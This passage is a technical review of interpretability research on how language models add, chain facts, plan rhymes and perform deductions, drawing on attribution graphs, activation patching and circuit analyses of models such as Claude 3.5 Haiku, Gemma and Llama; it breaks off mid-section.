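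### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers at Anthropic studied addition using learned features instead of neurons. They built an attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59. They recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to see what it responds to.

The graph contains two main routes to the answer. One uses only the last digits. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" feed a feature for that pair of digits, which promotes numbers ending in 5. The other estimates the sum's rough size, combining "about 36" with "about 60" to get "about 92". The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

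The researchers call features for pairs such as 6 and 9 lookup-table features, because they work like entries in a memorised addition table. There is a mathematical reason for a model to need such an intermediate step. Suppose that a single unit receives a signal g(a) from the first number and h(b) from the second, and that it becomes active when g(a) + h(b) is above zero. Then

[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

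If the unit is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so the unit must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which equal 4 and 6. No such unit can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in one step, but it can detect a particular pair of digits, and a later unit can combine all the pairs that give the same result. The account of GPT-J may be missing this kind of step, although evidence from one model doesn't establish how another works.

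Interventions mostly confirmed the graph. Suppressing the last-digit features for either number disrupted the last-digit route but left the size estimate largely intact, and suppressing the rough-size features did the reverse. Suppressing "ends in 6" made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the tens digit. The researchers warn against reading too much into that, because by the same logic suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

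None of this resembles the right-to-left carrying method that children learn, and it doesn't match Claude's own description. When asked how it got 95, Claude replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that are not sums. In a table of astronomical observations, it was active where a measurement of about 39 minutes had begun at minute 6, so the next number should be 45. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped predict the year 1995. The journal began in 1960, so its volume number plus 1959 gives the year. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected. The output of an addition feature can also be an intermediate result. For "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9" directly, but they also feed later steps that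 lead to 27.

The model uses the same small rule to add numbers in a sum, an observation log and a bibliography. This is better evidence that the rule is independent of content than success on new pairs of numbers. It remains unexplained how the model detects that a journal reference calls for addition and how it selects the numbers to add.

### From digits to words

All those examples contain numbers written in digits. A person who can add 2 and 5 can also add "two" and "five". In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same is true of language models. They gave 2,000 problems, in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words, to 13 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each problem had two or three numbers, each two or three digits long, joined by plus or minus signs.

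For each model and format, the researchers used attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching, to find the 1% of MLP units that most affected the answer. They then measured the overlap between the word and digit circuits as the number of units in both divided by the number in at least one.

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit | Correlation of overlap with accuracy across models |
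|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

An overlap of 0.145 means the two circuits share about a quarter of their units. Two random selections of 1% of the units would have an overlap of only about 0.005. The models also performed better on the formats with more overlap. The correlations across models are rough because there are only 13 models.

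De Varda and colleagues measured how much each worded problem engaged the model's digit circuit. Engagement was significantly higher on correctly solved problems in 12 of the 13 models for English, 11 for Spanish and 9 for Italian. The correlation between engagement and correctness was typically moderate, about 0.3 to 0.4. When a model barely used its digit circuit, its answer was almost always wrong, but using the circuit did not guarantee a right answer. Direct patching supported this link. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, restoring the digit circuit's activations had more effect on problems that the model solved, and the difference was significant in 32.

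In Llama-3.1-8B, the digit circuit explained 11.0% of the variation in correctness on English problems, about the same as the model's uncertainty over its next token (11.9%). On Spanish problems, the circuit explained 5.3% and uncertainty explained 20.4%. However, the circuit matched or beat probes trained specifically to predict correctness.

When the researchers balanced the samples so that each format had 80% correct answers, a circuit found in any of the four formats, not just digits, predicted success in every other. This suggests some common arithmetic machinery that worded problems often don't activate. De Varda and colleagues say they have identified sets of units, not the procedure those units carry out, so they can predict many failures but not explain them.

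### An algorithm, a set of rules, or both

When adding, general models represent numbers in a regular way, process last digits and rough size in parallel, and combine the results in later layers, rather than memorising each sum as a separate fact. Claude 3.5 Haiku applies the same rule about last digits in very different texts. The models have an algorithm for addition if the word means only an organised procedure of this kind, but not necessarily if it implies more.

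The best description at present is that general language models add using a collection of partial rules that read and write a shared representation of numbers. The heuristics account gives more detail about the rules, and the helix account gives more detail about the representation. The strengths of the rules determine whether the answer is correct, and rewriting the problem in words is often enough to break the process. General models therefore do not have an algorithm in the same sense as the network trained on addition modulo 113, where a single formula accounts for nearly everything.

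These accounts have held up on sums that the researchers did not use to develop them, but only within a narrow range. Nikankin et al. and Kantamneni and Tegmark both chose numbers small enough to be single tokens, and they patched only problems that the model solved. In Gemma-2-9B, every digit is a separate token, so the model must first combine the digits into numbers, and any model that adds numbers with dozens of digits has to pass carries from one token to the next. Neither account describes how a model does that.

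## Two-step facts and rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The studies of names and sums started from hundreds or thousands of prompts of the same kind. Ordinary sentences rarely come in such sets, so the Anthropic researchers who studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku worked on one prompt at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to a range of behaviours. In one case, the model seems to answer a question by working out an unstated fact that it never writes down. In another, it appears to choose a rhyme before it starts the line.

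### Building an attribution graph

MLP layers are the main obstacle to tracing a computation from feature to feature. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that a feature typically combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so a circuit that includes all of them may be too large to understand. They use a transcoder, an auxiliary network that learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, using features that are mostly inactive on any given token.

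Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

features at layer k = JumpReLU(encoder for layer k × residual stream at layer k)

reconstructed MLP output at layer m = Σ (decoder from k to m × features at layer k), summed over all layers k up to m

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training penalises reconstruction errors and feature activity, and the penalty on activity keeps most features at zero. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%.

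Replacing the MLP neurons with these features produces a replacement model that only roughly copies the original. In tests on a smaller model with 18 layers, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct, and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed at their values from the original model's run. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original, but because it is built to do so, the match isn't evidence that the two compute the answer in the same way.

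With attention and normalisation fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is linear, and a single number can describe it:

edge weight = activity of the source feature × connection weight to the target feature

All the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has a threshold of 3 and receives these inputs:

| Source | Activity | Connection weight | Edge weight |
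|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| "Dallas" feature | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Error node | | | −0.2 |

The total is 4.0, so the feature is active. It would be inactive without the "Texas" feature, because the total would be 2.0. An error node has no incoming edges, so nobody can trace its contribution further back.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues score each node by its influence on the output along all direct and indirect paths, then remove the weakest nodes. Their default setting keeps about a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), which uses an open version of the method, keeps enough features to account for 80% of the effect on the output and enough edges to account for 95% of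 the edges' total effect.

Researchers then label the remaining features by looking at the texts that activate them and the tokens they promote. They group features that play the same role on that prompt into supernodes, which appear as boxes in the published diagrams. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce this manual work.

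To test the finished graph, researchers suppress or activate a supernode in the original model and check whether other features and the output change as predicted. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring these effects. Some of the agreement is automatic. The procedure holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects on earlier features match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect on the second of ablating the first. Predictions were reasonably good for a few layers after an intervention and much worse many layers later.

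### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku assigns "Austin" a probability of 98%. The model might identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital, or it might have learned that Austin is a likely word in sentences about capitals and Dallas.

The attribution graph contains both routes. On the longer one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals in general. The Texas and capital features together promote "Austin", partly through "say Austin" features. The shortcut is an edge directly from the Dallas features to "Austin".

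Lindsey and colleagues used some judgement in grouping features into the "Texas" supernode. The features respond to particular contexts, such as law and government in Texas, and the researchers grouped them because they have the state in common on this prompt.

To check the graph, the researchers clamped each supernode to −2 times its normal activity. Suppressing the Dallas features also turned off the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals, with Albany at 34% probability and Sacramento at 33%. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made "Texas" the most likely next word. Suppressing the features for the word "state" left "Austin" at 91%, so the model relied very little on that word to get from the city to the state.

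A stronger test is to replace the intermediate fact. The researchers ran a matching prompt about Oakland, found its California features, and activated them on the Dallas prompt while suppressing the Texas features. The model answered "Sacramento". They repeated this with features from prompts about other places, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the following results:

| Features replacing Texas | Strength of activation | Top answer | Probability |
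|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The prompt was still about the state containing Dallas in every case, so the second step works on whichever place the intermediate features represent, including an empire that no longer exists. This is good evidence that the model keeps the operation "find the capital" at least partly separate from the place it applies to. Substituting places that were not US states took four times the strength. Lindsey and colleagues suggest this is because the features for those places fit less naturally into the circuit.

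The Dallas features stayed active throughout these swaps, so the shortcut was too weak to keep the answer as "Austin". The swaps don't show how much the shortcut normally contributes, because clamping the Texas features to a negative value pushes the model away from "Austin", while setting them to zero would only remove their support.

Whether this counts as a two-step computation also depends on the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which calls for "Denmark". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain into features at the first layer. It also hid a loop in which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other, and the original model may contain this loop too. "Dallas, then Texas, then Austin" therefore describes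 the order of the concepts, and each step between them may involve many operations.

### Silent two-hop answers in other studies

Researchers call questions like this one two-hop questions, because the answer requires two connected facts. Answering them without writing anything down is hard for a transformer because its layers run in a fixed order. If the model identifies Texas only in a late layer, too few layers may remain to look up its capital. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem. Yang and colleagues (2024) found that models relied on the two-hop route much more for some types of fact than for others.

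*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes the earlier evidence as mixed and inconclusive, partly because the training data may contain the full answer to a question about real facts. The paper avoids this problem by training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, such as that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python. When asked who created Kevin's favourite programming language, a model often answered correctly. No training text could have contained that answer, so the model must have combined the invented fact with its knowledge of who created Python. Models also succeeded when the two facts needed appeared together during training or in the prompt. The paper concludes that language models can certainly reason in two steps without writing out the first, but that it is unclear how this ability scales with model size.

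Because this experiment uses invented facts, the model can't have memorised the answer, but the experiment doesn't show how the model combines the two facts. The Dallas graph does show a route, through Texas, but its question is about places that must often appear together in the training data, so the model may also have memorised the answer.

A model that can combine two facts may still fail to pick out the right two when others are present. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) put the premises in the prompt, as in "Socrates is human. All humans are mortal." When they added distracting premises, language models tended to guess at random. A three-layer transformer that they trained on such problems also guessed at first, then abruptly reached 100% accuracy. This shows that transformers can learn to ignore distracting premises, at least on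 synthetic examples.

The Dallas result has also been found in another model. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode replicated the method on open models, whose weights anyone can download. In a report on the website Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a graph for the small model Gemma-2-2B, using the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Texas features became active first, followed by "say Austin" features, and the graph also contained shortcuts from Dallas to Austin. The mechanism therefore isn't unique to Claude or to one wording, although the replication used the same city and state.

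Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic also found an unstated intermediate step in a more practical task, medical diagnosis. Given a patient's symptoms, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for candidate diagnoses and used them to choose a follow-up question. They describe this case as quite simple, with textbook symptoms and one clear leading diagnosis.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

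The model was asked to continue a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues expected to find that the model improvised, reaching the last word before looking for one that rhymed and made sense, with features for rhyme and for meaning combining at the end of the line.

The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line. There, features for the final sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These features then promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line. The researchers noted that they were the ordinary features for those words, such as the one active when the model reads about rabbits.

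They first intervened on these features with the second line already written up to "starving". Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break cut the probability of "rabbit" from 81% to 2% and raised that of "habit" to 95%. Replacing the rhyme features with features for an "ee" sound made "chimpanzee" the most likely ending, with a probability of 42%.

The researchers also tried suppressing both candidates and activating features for "green" at each token in turn. This made the model more likely to end the line with "green" only when they intervened at the line break.

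The model might only store a word early and retrieve it later, without adapting the rest of the line to it. To test this, the researchers built a second graph for the word "like", in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features also appeared there and promoted features for comparisons, which lead naturally to a noun such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features and let the model continue from "His hunger was", it wrote "a powerful habit", without "like", so the intended ending had influenced the words leading up to it.

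The model's ending varies, however. When the researchers sampled the whole second line 500 times without intervention, 34% of the lines ended in "habit", 22% in "rabbit" and 34% in "it", which repeats the final word of the first line.

To test whether the effect extended to other verse, Lindsey and colleagues activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. A poem whose first line ended in "light" originally continued with "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" activated it continued with "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme. One published success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so either the features represent the animal more than the word or the scoring was lenient.

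These 25 poems show that the model can write towards a word that someone else has chosen, but they don't show whether it chooses one itself. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, the model may have been improvising, or it may have planned words for which the transcoder had no features.

### Planning in open models

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that being able to predict a model's future words from its activations is not enough to show planning. A model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict many tokens ahead, but it needs no plan. They require an internal representation of a future word that meets two conditions:

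1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce that word later.
2. Backward planning: it also causes the model to produce earlier words that make the later one fit.

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin might already be active at "Texas" and cause the model to say "Austin" two words later. That representation would meet only the first condition, because the model would write "is" anyway. The "rabbit" features meet both conditions, because they also influence "like".

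Hanna and Ameisen tested the conditions on five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their simplest task, the model had to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "an accountant", so choosing between "a" and "an" depends on a word the model has not yet written. Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an", in over 80% of cases that called for it. The two smallest models always chose "a".

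Attribution graphs for the larger models contained features for "accountant" that were active before the article. Setting such features to zero made the models less likely to choose "an" correctly, and multiplying them by five corrected many failures, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", perhaps because the models choose "a" by default.

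Boosting the "accountant" features promoted the token "an" much less when Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features. Most of the effect must therefore pass through intermediate features that select the article, rather than coming directly from the "accountant" features. A task on "is" and "are" gave further evidence that the smaller models could find the answer but failed to plan for it. They could work out that one dog was left, yet they still produced "there are 1 dog".

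The rhyming tests gave less evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen generated 985 first lines of couplets, and the larger models completed more than half of them with a rhyme. The models often identified a rhyming word in advance (forward planning), but even the large ones seldom chose earlier words to lead up to it (backward planning). When the researchers steered models towards a chosen word in prose, they found both kinds. Both increased with model size, but forward planning developed faster.

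The strongest part of the rabbit result, that the model writes a line towards its ending, has therefore not been reproduced with couplets in these models. Claude 3.5 Haiku may be better at planning than they are, but the two studies also used different transcoders and poems. Lindsey and colleagues made no claim about how often Haiku plans beyond their few examples.

The features behind a planned rhyme may not correspond neatly to its sound. In open models, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that predicting a rhyme for "bent" involved dedicated features for the right sound, but also features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es". They could not tell whether the models combine these rough cues or whether the transcoder had split one feature into several.

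### What the graphs miss

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this is difficult to quantify, and the estimate reflects how well they felt they understood the model, not how accurately the graphs predict it. The published cases come from the successful quarter, and even in those the researchers believe they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They present the cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist and make no claim about how common they are.

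*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* lists six situations in which the method fails:

| Situation | Why the graph is uninformative |
|---|---|
| Reasoning that doesn't turn on one decisive token | Each graph explains a single output token |
| Prompts of more than about a hundred tokens | The researchers had not scaled the method further, and longer prompts can give more complicated graphs |
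| Long chains of silent steps | Tracing loses information at every step, and the errors compound |
| Obscure names or disguised wording | The transcoder lacks the relevant features, so error nodes dominate |
| Questions about why the model did not do something | The graph includes only active features by default |
| Copying a word from earlier in the prompt | The graph links the two occurrences but doesn't explain why the model chose that word |

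The first three are common in general reasoning and matter most for long written answers. They don't arise in the Dallas and rabbit examples, because each prompt is short and has an obvious word to explain.

One of the clearest failures of tracing involved disguised wording. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitalization. The model refused, but they could not trace what triggered the refusal because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node.

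Because the method holds attention fixed, the graph shows what information an attention head moved but not why the head attended where it did. For example, given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows little besides an edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, so it misses the matching step that the older account of induction heads explains. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method might count as a regression here.

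When given a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B", the option for 1945. The attribution graph traced this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but not to anything that identified 1945 as the right year. The researchers searched manually and found three features that were active on correct options, and interventions confirmed that these features were important. They could still only guess how the model used them to direct its attention.

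### Tracing attention and generalising from one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues also suggested a way to explain attention. A head decides how much to attend from one token to another by comparing a query from the first with a key from the second, so the attention score can be split into contributions from pairs of features:

attention score = Σ (activity of query feature i × activity of key feature j × weight of the pair), summed over all pairs i, j

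In the "Aunt Sally" example, an important pair might be "the current token is Aunt" on the query side and "the preceding token was Aunt" on the key side. The drawback is the number of pairs, which could reach 235 × 235, or about 55,000, for a single head comparing two tokens with 235 active features each. Several heads may also contribute to the same behavior, in which case examining only one would be misleading.

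*Tracing Attention Computation through Feature Interactions* has since extended attribution graphs to attention. Nobody had reproduced this extension on open models when Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues surveyed the field. The basic method has spread faster. Anthropic released an open-source library for building the graphs, and users had generated over 7,000 of them on Neuronpedia by then. Newer tools include *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training cross-layer transcoders on a larger scale.

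Even with an explanation of attention, it would still be difficult to generalise from one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Features also became more specific as the transcoders grew larger. Grouping features by hand makes one graph readable, but a different subset of the group may be active on the next prompt.

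The features can also be narrower than the computation they are meant to describe. Goodfire AI built a graph for GPT-2's completion of "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next number should be above 11. One feature was active only when the first year ended in a number close to 11. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which has no obvious use. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say this account differs somewhat from an earlier one of the same task, and they attribute the narrowness to the transcoder's training, which rewards sparse activity. For the same reason, graphs of addition show lookup-table features rather than the helix that other researchers found.

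The researchers describe attribution graphs as "execution traces" of single prompts, as opposed to general algorithms. Merging graphs from many related prompts could be one way to move towards general algorithms. The five swaps on the Dallas prompt are a small step in that direction, because they test whether the same procedure works for different places. But the researchers generalised the rule "identify the place, then find its capital" from those cases. The graph does not show how the model stores the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, or which other facts and relations the two-step route would work for.

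## Deduction from rules given in the prompt

A question about the capital of Texas tests knowledge as well as reasoning, because the model has to supply the facts itself. A deduction puzzle can instead state everything needed in the prompt. For example, a person who is told that all wugs are daxes and that all daxes are red can conclude that all wugs are red without knowing what a wug is. An operation in a language model that worked like this on any subject would be the strongest form of general reasoning that a circuit study could find.

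### Finding a path through a tree

In an early success, *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studied a small transformer, with six layers and one attention head per layer, trained only to find paths in trees. In a tree, every node except the root has exactly one parent. The prompt lists the parent–child pairs in shuffled order, followed by the goal and the root, and the network has to write the path from the root to the goal. It wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 trees that were not in its training data. Memorisation can't explain this, because the network had trained on only a small fraction of the possible trees.

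The search is easier backwards. A node can have two children, so a path down from the root may reach a dead end, but only one path leads up from the goal. Take a small tree with the edges 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 2→5, 3→6, 3→7, 5→8 and 5→9. The root is 1 and the goal is 8, three levels down. Before writing its first step, the network does the following:

| Layer | What the attention head does | Path stored at the final position |
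|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies each parent to its child's position, and the goal to the final position | 8 |
| 2 | Finds the edge that ends in 8 and copies the parent | 8, 5 |
| 3 | Finds the edge that ends in 5 and copies the parent | 8, 5, 2 |
| 4 | Finds the edge that ends in 2 and copies the parent | 8, 5, 2, 1 |

The climb reaches the root through 2, so the network outputs 2. It then repeats the climb to output 5, and again to output 8. Brinkmann and colleagues call the attention heads that do the climbing deduction heads. They copy the token before a match, whereas induction heads copy the token after it.

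They tested this account with causal scrubbing. If the head in layer 3 writes the node two levels above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node in that position. Swapping these outputs preserved nearly all of the network's performance on paths of up to five steps.

The explanation also implies a limit on path length, because layer 1 prepares the edges and only five layers remain for climbing. For longer paths, the network starts extra climbs from other nodes, stores them at positions it doesn't otherwise use, such as commas, and joins the pieces at the end. Replacing the activations at those positions had no effect on paths of up to four steps, very little effect on paths of five and a significant effect on longer ones. The last two layers also contain a fallback, which favours children of the current node that have children of their own.

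This is a real deduction procedure, and it works on unfamiliar trees. But the network had learned nothing else, and Brinkmann and colleagues say their findings don't support the claim that transformers can reason in general. The limit on depth applies only when a model reasons without writing out its steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies one-layer transformers that write out the path from the goal up to the root and then reverse it.

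### Choosing the relevant rule and fact

A general language model has to find the relevant rule in a prompt that also contains irrelevant ones. *A Implies B* (2024) examines how Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B do this on problems with two rules and three facts:

- Rules: P or Q implies R. S implies T.
- Facts: P is false. Q is true. S is true.
- Question: what is the truth value of R?

After a few solved examples, the model should answer with a short proof that begins with "Q is true". The researchers focused on the first letter of the proof. To choose it, the model must first find the right rule and fact without writing anything.

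Their main contrast pair changed only the question, from R to T, so that the proof should begin with S. In Gemma-2-9B, patching between the two prompts identified 13 attention heads, which fall into four families:

| Family | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating heads | 4 | At the queried letter, attend to the rule that has this letter as its conclusion |
| Rule-moving heads | 3 | Carry information about that rule to the end of the prompt |
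| Fact-processing heads | 4 | Attend to the relevant fact |
| Decision heads | 2 | Attend to the letter that should begin the proof |

To test the circuit, the researchers ran the prompt about R but froze every attention head outside the circuit at its activations from the prompt about T. The circuit's 13 heads restored 94% of the model's normal preference for Q over S. When these heads were frozen too, the score was −100%, a full preference for S. Removing only the fact-processing heads from the circuit lowered the score to 17%, and removing any other family made it negative. The MLP layers were not frozen in this test or in the test of the name circuit. Patching individual MLP layers had little effect, except for the first.

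More specific interventions supported the proposed roles. Swapping the order of the two rules doesn't change the answer, but it should disrupt a head that locates one of them. Patching in the keys from the reordered rules had the largest effects in the rule-locating heads, and changing the facts had the largest effect in the fact-processing heads.

The paper describes the models as lazy because they seem to do most of their reasoning only once they reach the question. The main contrast pair couldn't have revealed earlier reasoning, because its two prompts are identical up to the question. The swaps of rules and facts are better evidence on this point.

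The four families of heads explain the order of the steps better than they explain how the models apply the logic. The analysis relies mostly on where the heads attend, a limitation stated in the paper. In the example above, a model could choose Q without computing "or", by finding a letter that appears in the rule and is listed as true in the facts. The researchers analysed Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B only on "or" problems. They also gave Gemma-2-27B "and" problems, and found that it had extra heads that attended to "and" and "or" and strongly affected the answer when the word changed. Those heads are the best candidates for a logical operation, but the analysis of this model was only partial because it required so much computation.

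### Syllogisms and beliefs about the world

A circuit can also reach valid conclusions by a method that doesn't look much like logic. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) studied how GPT-2 Medium completes syllogisms such as "All F are G. All G are H. Therefore, all F are". The right answer is H, and the main alternative is G. To find the components involved, they replaced the second G with a new letter, which breaks the link between the premises.

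They describe four stages:

1. Early heads recognise "all F are" from the first premise and promote G, which followed it there.
2. Induction heads register that G occurs twice.
3. A head in layer 11, acting at the position of H, attends to the second G and writes information that lowers G's logit.
4. Later heads carry this information and H itself to the final position, where H overtakes G.

This resembles the name circuit, which also suppresses a repeated word so that the model predicts another. Kim and colleagues call this mechanism error correction and contrast it with how a human expert applies rules of inference. The difference would matter for an invalid argument. From "All F are G" and "All H are G", it doesn't follow that all F are H, but a circuit that suppresses any repeated term would still favour H. The 15 forms of syllogism they tested are all valid, so the results don't show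 whether the circuit can distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones.

On valid arguments, the circuit still worked when the researchers replaced letters with numbers or "all" with "each". After these changes, ablating the circuit still damaged performance, and keeping only its heads still restored performance. The circuit also worked with ordinary words if the premises were true, as in an argument that men are mortal because they are human.

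The circuit was still necessary when a premise was false, as in "All pilots are people, all people are blond, therefore all pilots are blond." For such arguments, however, its heads alone could not restore the model's performance, so other heads also contribute. Kim and colleagues suspect that these carry knowledge about the world.

They checked this by changing the subject of the argument. The choice between "blond" and "people" should not depend on whether the argument is about pilots or nurses. With letters, changing the subject had almost no effect on average. With words, it lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.66, about three times the original value, but the effect varied greatly between prompts. So the mechanism found with letters is only part of what the model uses for arguments about real things.

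The circuit also applies to a limited range of logical forms. Kim and colleagues report that it was necessary and sufficient for every form on which GPT-2 Medium scored at least 60%, but only four of the 15 forms met that threshold. Accuracy was 67% on the original form and as low as 4% on others. They found compatible patterns of suppression in Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, but two Qwen models applied the suppression at a different position.

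### From tokens to variables

Letters in a syllogism stand for anything, and a system that reasons with them needs some way to represent "whatever F is". Evidence for such variables comes from Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama3-70B two complete lines of arbitrary words and one incomplete line:

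- cat ^ lamp ^ cat
- river ^ seven ^ river
- moon ^ glass ^

Each complete line follows the pattern ABA, so the answer is "moon". If the pattern were ABB, the answer would be "glass". The model got 95% of these problems right. Since the words are random, the model can't rely on which words usually occur together.

Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of attention head solve the problem in turn:

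1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, turn words into variables. At the second "cat", they attend to the first "cat" and copy mainly its place in the line, not its identity. This marks the word as an A.
2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, complete the pattern. From the end of the prompt, they attend to the third word of each complete line, find an A both times and predict another A.
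3. **Retrieval heads**, in late layers, fetch the word. They attend to the A in the incomplete line, which is "moon", and raise its logit.

The main test used a second prompt with the first two words of every line reversed: "lamp ^ cat ^ cat", "seven ^ river ^ river" and "glass ^ moon ^". This prompt follows ABB, so its answer is also "moon". The third word of each complete line is unchanged too, but it is now a B. If the early heads passed on the word itself, patching their outputs from the second prompt into the first would have no effect. If they passed on the variable, the patched model should answer with the B in the first prompt's last line, "glass", which is not the answer to either prompt.

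Patching pushed the model towards "glass". The effect appeared at the third word of each complete line in early layers and at the end of the prompt in middle layers, as the account predicts. Another contrast pair, which kept the pattern but swapped "moon" and "glass" in the last line, identified the retrieval heads. Ablating the most important heads of any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to nearly zero. Ablating unimportant heads in the same layers had a comparable effect only when almost all the heads were ablated.

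The symbolic induction heads were mostly different from ordinary induction heads, with a correlation of only 0.13 between the scores for the two roles. They overlapped strongly with heads known to produce function vectors, which represent a task that a model infers from examples.

These results show that the model partly separates its representation of a word's role from its representation of the word itself. The outputs of the first two kinds of head still contained some information about the words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this incomplete separation could explain why content affects a model's reasoning, as it did in the syllogisms.

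The two patterns also leave some doubt about what the variables are. A is always the first word in a line and B the second, so "find the value of A" and "copy the first word" predict the same answers. Calling this symbol processing is reasonable if a symbol only has to mark a role. The experiment doesn't show that the model could use the same variables in a more complicated rule.

### When networks learn to use roles

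*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) reproduced only part of this mechanism in small networks trained from scratch on a similar task with one complete example. The transformers developed symbol abstraction heads, but not the other two kinds. Instead, their later layers gradually rotated the representations of the two candidate words so that the one that fit the pattern lined up with the output. Webb also worked on the original study, so the replication isn't independent.

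To find out when networks learn roles, Li and Webb altered the activation at the third word of the example:

new activation = old activation − average activation for ABA + average activation for ABB

This should make an ABA prompt behave like an ABB prompt, and reversing the signs should do the opposite. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the answer changes to the one the other pattern requires. It depended heavily on how varied the training data was:

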